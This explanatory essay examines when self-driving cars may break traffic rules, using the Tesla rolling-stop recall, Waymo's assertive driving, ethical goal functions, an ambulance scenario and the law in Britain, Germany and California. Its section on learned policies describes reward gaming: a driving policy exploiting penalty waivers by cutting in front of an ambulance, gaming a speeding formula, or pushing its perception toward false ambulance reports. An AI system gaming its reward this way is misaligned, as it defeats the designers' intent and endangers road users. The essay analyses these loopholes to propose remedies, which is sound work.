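Tesla wrote an unlawful custom into its software on purpose. In October 2020 it gave some drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" software a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, lists the conditions. The car rolled through only if

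- the driver had switched the function on,
- the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph,
- it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection,
- it had sufficient visibility, and
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise it stopped completely. The function is structured like a legal exception in a formula, and was probably stricter than many human drivers. But Motor Authority points out that rolling stops are illegal in most states.

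NHTSA met with Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 affected cars and disable the function with a software update. The stated reason was that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. The recall report doesn't mention traffic law. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

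The absence of known crashes is weak evidence of safety, because the function had few users and nobody published how often it was active. The conditions also depended on what the car detected, so it could roll through the intersection if it missed a cyclist. A car that always stops has more time to detect the cyclist, so the legal duty to stop provides some protection against perception errors.

Tesla could easily remove the custom of rolling through stop signs because its engineers had written it as a separate function. If a policy had learned the custom by imitation, there would be no such function to switch off. A year later, incomplete stops were also among the faults that led to a much larger recall of the same software, covering 362,758 cars (Fortune, 2023).

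### "Confidently assertive" robotaxis

Waymo's cars were once known for extreme politeness. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that people in San Francisco noticed a change in 2025. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Another accelerated as soon as a pedestrian was no longer in front of it. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo that had made a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it.

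Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. Ludwick's examples included driving around a stopped delivery truck even if this means crossing a double yellow line. Waymo says its cars are designed to respect the rules of the road and to stop completely at stop signs.

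Assertiveness explains some of the reported incidents better than others. Setting off promptly at a four-way stop follows a local custom. But an illegal U-turn in front of a police car doesn't help traffic flow, and the software may have missed the sign.

Reactions were mixed. A regular passenger who had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car was now happy to take Waymos downtown. The pedestrian startled by the accelerating car preferred the older, stricter driving. Another resident disliked waiting behind a Waymo that stopped fully on an empty street, but didn't entirely trust the cars to judge when rolling through was safe.

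Some press coverage was harsher. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Joe Wilkins called the reprogramming a "bizarre move" that undermined the case for the cars' safety, and an insurance trade magazine ran the headline *Robotaxi hooligans*.

Waymo says its cars have had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers. That figure includes earlier, more cautious driving, so it can't show whether the change made the cars safer or more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues' crash data end in December 2024, before these reports.

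### Fitting in or setting an example

The experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) disagreed about how far automated cars should adapt to local driving customs. One wanted the cars to recognize customs such as who usually yields. Another thought they should obey the law even where human drivers routinely ignore it, for example at roundabouts. The study recommends that the cars account for local yielding customs without reinforcing unsafe practices.

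The argument for following driving customs is that being predictable to others is part of being safe. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* warns that a car that strictly follows legal norms may confuse drivers who follow social ones. The argument is convincing for customs that fill gaps in the law, because a car has to take its turn somehow and breaks no rule by doing it the way others expect. It is much weaker for rolling stops, because drivers know that a car may stop at a stop sign, and the driver behind has to stop at the same line.

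Speeding is the hardest case. On Wongpiromsarn's highway, where the limit is 65 mph and most people drive at 80, a driver going 80 who is 50 m behind a law-abiding car would reach it in about seven and a half seconds unless they slowed down or changed lanes. Waymo's cars were rear-ended at a low rate, but that doesn't show whether driving at the limit in faster traffic is dangerous, because driverless Waymos didn't use freeways during the period Teoh and colleagues studied.

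The opposing argument is that automated cars could improve bad customs, and that copying those customs would make them harder to change. A single car that keeps to the speed limit sets the pace for everyone stuck behind it on a road with one lane in each direction, but drivers can go around it on a wider road.

People may also take advantage of careful automated cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a driver who did this habitually. If many drivers did the same, these cars would create a new bad custom rather than correct an old one.

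## When breaking a traffic rule is justified

A driver might break the law by rolling through a stop sign on an empty street to save a few seconds, or by steering onto the sidewalk to avoid hitting a child. Few people would object to the second. Reasons for breaking a traffic rule fall into four groups, and a formula can capture some of them much better than others.

### Four reasons for departing from a rule

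Sometimes the law itself makes an exception. Section 34 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 generally forbids driving off the road or on a footpath, but it allows driving on land within 15 yards of a road for the sole purpose of parking. A formula can state the distance (13.7 m), but it can only approximate the driver's purpose, by requiring that the vehicle eventually parks.

In other cases, an official directs traffic against the signs. A formula can rank the official's instructions above lights and signs in advance, as Dutch law does. But each instruction is known only when it is given, so the vehicle has to interpret a raised hand or a police car holding back traffic.

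Necessity covers breaches that prevent a greater harm. Section 34 protects drivers from conviction if they prove that their purpose was "saving life or extinguishing fire or meeting any other like emergency". A developer can write a formula for a foreseen emergency, such as a child ahead when the car is too close to stop and the sidewalk is clear, but nobody can list every "like emergency", and there is very little case law on what the phrase covers.

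The remaining reason for breaking a rule is convenience, which isn't a legal justification, though it is often the easiest reason to formalize. Tesla's rolling-stop function, for example, had a precise list of conditions but was still illegal in most states.

Necessity is sometimes hard to distinguish from convenience. The car-parts supplier Aptiv argues that automated vehicles must break some rules for safety, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a double-parked truck. Crossing mainly saves time if the truck's driver will be back in a minute, but if the truck has broken down, waiting behind it may block the road for hours. Aptiv's other example, stopping at a green light for a jaywalker, doesn't break a rule, because a green light permits a driver to go but doesn't require it.

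### The case for ethical goal functions

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended careful thought about when automated vehicles might be allowed not to comply with traffic rules. Its report was Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Three members of that group helped to develop the recommendation into a longer argument a year later. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, reason as follows:

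1. Obeying every traffic rule does not always cause the least harm.
2. Existing rules leave such cases to human discretion. They use terms like "due care", and the police overlook many small breaches. Automated vehicles lack this discretion, and they record every breach.
3. New rules written specially for automated vehicles would not solve the problem, because nobody can foresee every situation.
4. A vehicle can't learn from examples when to break a rule. The relevant situations are rare, and examples don't reveal the values behind a decision.
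5. People must therefore state those values in an *ethical goal function*, which scores the vehicle's possible actions, and elected legislators should be responsible for it.

Reed and colleagues support this with two cases from a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform. The consultation received 178 responses in 2018–19 from vehicle makers, police forces, charities, individuals and others.

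The first case was speeding. Some respondents would never allow it, partly because any tolerance would become the real limit. Others would allow it briefly, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives, and some suggested a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. Nobody wanted automated vehicles to go much faster than the limit. Speeding so briefly achieves little, since driving 10 km/h over the limit for 5 seconds gains only 14 m.

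Another suggestion was to let vehicles slow down gradually after a sign that lowers the limit. An automated vehicle with a good map doesn't need this exception. Slowing from 100 to 50 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 145 m, so the vehicle can start braking that far before the sign.

The second case was driving onto the pavement (sidewalk). Most respondents would accept this as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would accept it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, citing the danger to children and to people with impaired sight or hearing. The respondents chose to take part, so these shares don't measure public opinion.

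### Objections to the argument

Some respondents rejected the claim that speeding can be safer. They said a driver should not start a maneuver that requires speeding, or should abandon it. This is a good answer for an overtake that was risky from the start. It is less convincing when an oncoming car appears halfway through and another vehicle has closed the gap behind, because the driver can no longer drop back.

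Prosecutors can still decide which breaches to pursue, although a log makes them all visible. The log may even help them decide, because it can show whether there was an emergency.

Reed and colleagues infer from the respondents' disagreement about when a car may mount the pavement that rules can't settle even simple cases. But that disagreement is about values, which a legislature would also have to settle to define a goal function. If it could agree on the function, it could probably also agree on a list of exceptions. The list would be incomplete, as Reed and colleagues say, but it might still cover most cases that arise.

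The claim about learning is less convincing now. Language models can discuss which rule should give way in a situation that nobody listed, and some driving models produce a written explanation with each action. But the explanation may not reflect what determined the action, so accountability remains a concern.

The biggest gap is in the conclusion, where Reed and colleagues give no example of a goal function. They list factors it might include for speed, such as collision risk, weather and the behavior of other road users, but give no formula or weights. They want it to consider the action itself and how it appears to others, as well as outcomes. A car that drives along the pavement close to a café table might then score badly even if it touches nobody. Somebody would have to assign a number to how bad that is, which brings back the difficulty of formalizing words like "reasonable".

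Their own remarks on predictability raise another problem. If people expect automated vehicles always to stop at red lights, one that sometimes drives through may endanger people who rely on it to stop. If the exceptions were published, people could at least know when to expect this.

### An ambulance at a red light

Suppose the ego vehicle is first in line at a red light, with parked cars beside it. An ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. The light will stay red for another 30 seconds. The ego vehicle could let the ambulance through by rolling 5 m past the stop line and moving aside.

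The law on making way for emergency vehicles differs between countries. Under Rule 219 of the Highway Code, British drivers should let them pass while complying with all traffic signs, so the ego vehicle should wait at a red light. Section 38 of Germany's StVO requires other road users to clear the way immediately but doesn't mention red lights.

A developer can choose among three designs:

| Design | What the ego vehicle does | Main weakness |
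|---|---|---|
| Never break a rule, and stop instead | Waits for green | Blocks the ambulance |
| Break rules only in listed situations | Rolls forward if it detects a listed situation | The list or the detection may be wrong |
| Weigh the harms each time | Rolls forward if it estimates that waiting is more dangerous | The estimates may be wrong |

A policy that never breaks a traffic rule is the easiest to verify, and a checker for the red-light rule would report perfect compliance. But stopping can also cause harm. *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (The Patriot KEIB AM 1150, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month.

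Some formalized rules list the situations in which a car may break them. Manas and Paschke's formula, for example, permits crossing the line when a priority vehicle is behind. In their test of a car that stays put, the ambulance hits it, but they had moved the car and left the ambulance on its original path. A real ambulance driver would brake, so the test exaggerates the harm of waiting.

The formula also doesn't check for cross traffic. A developer could add conditions requiring a siren, a clear junction and no other way for the ambulance to pass. Each condition prevents some wrongful crossings but gives the vehicle something else to misjudge. If it judges each of four conditions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time. The conditions also wouldn't cover a private car taking someone who is bleeding to death to a hospital.

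False alarms are a bigger problem because ambulances are rare. Suppose an ambulance is behind the ego vehicle at 1 in 1,000 red lights, and the detector detects 95% of them but raises a false alarm at 1% of the other red lights. Over 100,000 red lights, it would produce 95 correct reports and 999 false ones. If the vehicle rolled forward at every report, there would be no ambulance behind it more than nine times out of ten.

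**Weighing harms.** This design can take the uncertainty into account. Suppose that, per million such situations, waiting causes 100 serious injuries or deaths if the ambulance is real and none if it isn't, while rolling forward causes 10 in either case. The ego vehicle should then roll forward only if the chance that the ambulance is real is above 10%. When the detector above reports an ambulance, that chance is about 9%, so the vehicle should wait. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead, the chance would be about 49%, and the vehicle should roll forward.

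These harm figures are invented, and a developer would have trouble finding real ones. If waiting caused only 5 serious injuries or deaths per million, the ego vehicle should never cross. A vehicle can also prioritize the wrong danger. Federal records list 13 incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed highway construction areas, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In some of the San Francisco Bay Area cases, the software prioritized avoiding other hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone properly. These details don't show whether the software used weights or a ranking, but either could produce this mistake.

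Reed and colleagues rejected the idea of using a goal function only in emergencies, because nobody can describe in advance the unusual situations that should activate it. Their alternative is to apply it all the time. The vehicle would then re-evaluate even ordinary rules at every moment, and small errors in the function could cause many needless breaches.

### What a learned policy does with an exception

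An exception that lowers the penalty for breaking a traffic rule makes the situations where it applies more rewarding, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning may learn to misuse the exception by bringing those situations about.

Suppose the reward function deducts 1 point per second of waiting and 50 points for running a red light, but waives the 50 points if a priority vehicle is behind the ego vehicle. With 40 seconds of red left, the ego vehicle waits and loses 40 points. If an ambulance then approaches in the next lane, moving in front of it loses 2 points but lets the ego vehicle run the light without penalty, so the policy gains 38 points by getting in the ambulance's way.

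An allowance for brief speeding has a similar loophole. A developer might write the 5-second limit as

$$G\big(v > v_{\max} \rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\, (v \le v_{\max})\big)$$

or, in words: whenever the vehicle is over the limit, it must be back within the limit at some point in the next 5 seconds. A policy could satisfy this by speeding for 4.9 seconds, slowing down for an instant and speeding up again, for the whole trip.

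Emergencies can be self-inflicted too. If the reward waives the penalty for crossing a solid line when a collision is otherwise unavoidable, a policy that follows too closely will qualify more often. A court can ask how the driver got into the emergency. A formula can do something similar with H, for "historically", which requires a condition to have held throughout a past interval:

$$\text{collision unavoidable in lane} \wedge H_{[0,10]}\,(\text{safe distance} \wedge \text{within speed limit})$$

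The exception then applies only if the ego vehicle obeyed both rules for the previous 10 seconds. This condition discourages tailgating when used in a reward, but it would be dangerous in a safety layer, because a vehicle that had been speeding 8 seconds earlier would not be allowed to swerve around a child. The safety layer should permit the swerve, and the reward can penalize the earlier speeding.

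A policy may also learn to detect an exception where none exists, such as an ambulance that would justify running a red light. If the reward depends on the simulator's true state, running the light without an ambulance present incurs the full penalty, provided that training includes such cases. If the reward instead depends on labels from the vehicle's own vision system, a false report of an ambulance removes the penalty. If training also adjusted the network that produces the labels, it would push that network toward reporting ambulances at red lights.

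These risks follow from how rewards work, but driving experiments have provided little direct evidence of them. Bogdoll and colleagues' blocked-lane experiment could not have revealed them, because the simulator placed an obstacle in every scenario.

One remedy is to remove the incentive to misuse the exception. In the ambulance example, the designer could penalize the vehicle for every second until the light turns green, whether or not it crosses the line. Moving in front of the ambulance would then lose 2 points and gain nothing. The policy would also need an incentive to make way, such as a penalty for every second that the vehicle delays the ambulance. Training should also include similar cases where the exception does not apply, such as an ambulance without its siren on.

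### Who answers for a breach

Great Britain has passed its main law on self-driving vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the detailed rules are not finished. The Act lets the government authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. It defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it doesn't demand perfect compliance.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June 2026, sets out ten draft safety principles. The first is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, with no stated exception for emergencies. Others are to minimize harm when safety risks occur and to respond safely to instructions from emergency services. The draft doesn't specify which principle takes priority when they conflict. For the car in front of the ambulance, the first principle favors waiting, even though moving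 might reduce harm.

The regulated body that keeps the vehicle up to the required standard will be responsible for meeting the principles and can face sanctions. The Act generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the vehicle drove itself. The emergency defense in Section 34, however, depends on a person's purpose in driving. Reed and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could use the goal function to show why its vehicle acted as it did.

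The consultation on the principles closed on September 9, 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). A 2018 act lets the government list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) wrote in June that it had not listed any.

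Germany amended its Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz) in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. If such a vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk state, usually by stopping safely. It then proposes a maneuver to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it. This procedure suits a blocked lane better than the ambulance scenario, where the vehicle can continue lawfully by waiting for the light to turn green. It also depends on the supervisor's judgment, which can be wrong, just as Waymo's remote assistant misjudged the school bus in Austin.

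The German act also requires a vehicle to put protecting human life first. When danger to one person or another is unavoidable, the vehicle may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age. The vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries and damage even when not at fault.

California allows exceptions in general terms. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or other road users. This would cover swerving over a line to avoid a cyclist. It is less clear whether the exception covers breaking a rule to make way for an ambulance heading to a patient at home, because the patient isn't a road user.

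The certification doesn't prevent the police from acting. Since July 1, 2026, officers who observe an alleged traffic violation by an automated vehicle have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed that the driving put others at risk. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit. The department investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). A justified breach can therefore still lead to a notice, and the company would have to explain the breach during the investigation.

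Emergency officials can also give orders to whole fleets. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must then direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes. Such an electronic order is much easier to formalize than a police officer's gesture.

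On November 11, 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It cited two incidents, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In one, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. In the other, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car. To resume driverless service there, it must show that its vehicles can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.
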